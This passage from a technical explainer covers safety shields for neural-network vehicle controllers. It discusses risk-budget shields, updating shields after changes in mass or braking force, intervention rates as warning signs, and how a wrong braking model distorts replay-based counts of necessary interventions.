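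The same paper proposes shields that keep track of risk over a whole run. An optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the controller has taken and allows only the safest actions once the total would pass the limit. It never blocks a safe controller, but an unsafe one can still exceed the limit, because the shield cannot observe what the controller would have done if chance had turned out differently. A pessimistic shield uses the worst case for those other outcomes. This guarantees the limit, but in the experiments the shield permitted no more than one that rejects every avoidable risk. A third kind starts strict and gradually permits more of the choices recorded in earlier runs, checking each time that the total risk stays within the limit. It is updated only between runs, because updating during a run can break the guarantee.

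The paper's proof that no shield can combine a guaranteed limit with maximal permissiveness is compatible with the result of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who prove that their shield accepts every policy that is safe under the worst allowed probabilities. Their result holds because the controller must also specify how it will divide its permitted risk among the possible next states. In the earlier coin-toss example, a controller that would act recklessly only after heads would assign all of its risk to heads, so the shield would block the fatal action after tails. A network that has already been trained does not specify this division, so something else has to divide the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a simple rule of thumb in their experiments.

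### Checking the shield after a change

Engineers often know that a machine has changed but forget that its shield depends on the old values. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* proposes linking the shield to the other engineering models of the machine, so that entering a new mass or braking force automatically updates the shield.

The paper tests this on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. Its shield keeps the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance

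m·v²/(2F)

where m is the mass, v the speed towards the obstacle and F the braking force. The controllers trained with m = 1 and F = 2, which would give the familiar 25 metres at 10 m/s. The experiment then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5. At the same speed, the heaviest vehicle would need 40 metres and the one with the weakest brakes 100.

With the old shield, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Updating the shield eliminated them. Retraining the controller as well made little difference in most cases. However, the updated shield received the exact new values, whereas on a real vehicle someone would have to measure how much the brakes had worn.

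#### The intervention rate as a warning

The paper also examines whether the intervention rate can show that the shield and the controller are no longer well matched. After the update, the rate rose when the brakes were weak, because the shield had to keep longer distances. But it was also higher for lighter vehicles and those with stronger acceleration, which reached the goal about as often as before or more often. A high rate alone therefore does not show that something is wrong, and the paper recommends combining it with measures of how well the vehicle performs its task.

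A low intervention rate does not prove safety either, because the shield checks the network's actions against its model, not against the real machine. In the example with worn brakes, the shield did not intervene until two seconds after the car had begun to brake, well after a collision had become unavoidable. However, if the rate suddenly changes while the network stays the same, the machine, its sensors or its surroundings have probably changed.

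Comparing the shield's predictions with what happens next gives an earlier warning. With the worn brakes, the shield predicted a closing speed of 8 m/s after the first second of braking, and the car would have measured 9. The difference shows that the brakes delivered half the deceleration assumed in the model. By then this car could no longer avoid a crash, but a gentle brake test at the start of the trip would have revealed the same fault.

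One of the shields that Prebet and colleagues used normally checks whether the surroundings behave as modelled and applies its safety rules only while they do. Their simulator differed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most situations, so they replaced it with a looser test of whether the current state lay in the region covered by the proof. Even that test needed adjusting, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range. An engineer who uses such a check has to decide what the machine should do when the check fails, because switching off the shield leaves the network unsupervised in unfamiliar conditions.

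### Errors that a replay repeats

A wrong model also distorts the counts of needless interventions and missed dangers. The replay test, which switches off the shield to see whether the network would have crashed, does not correct the counts if it runs on the same model.

Suppose a car's brakes can slow it at 4 m/s², but the shield's model uses 2 m/s². The car is 34 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, and the network would hold its speed for one second and then brake. That would leave a gap of 24 metres when braking starts. The shield intervenes because, under its model, the car needs 25 metres to stop closing. A replay of the network's plan with the modelled brakes ends in a crash, so the experimenter counts the intervention as necessary, even though the real car would have stopped closing with 11.5 metres to spare.

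If the real car can brake at only 1 m/s², the shield is too permissive instead. At 40 metres it lets the network hold its speed, so there is no intervention to replay. Simulating the whole run on the same model would not reveal the danger either, because the simulated car stops closing the gap with 5 metres left, while the real car crashes.

An experimenter can only find such errors by running the replay on something other than the shield's own model. The collisions in CARLA and the faults in the highway simulator were found because the proof and the simulator were developed separately. Two simulators can still share a mistake, such as the same wrong braking figure, which only measurements from the real car would reveal.
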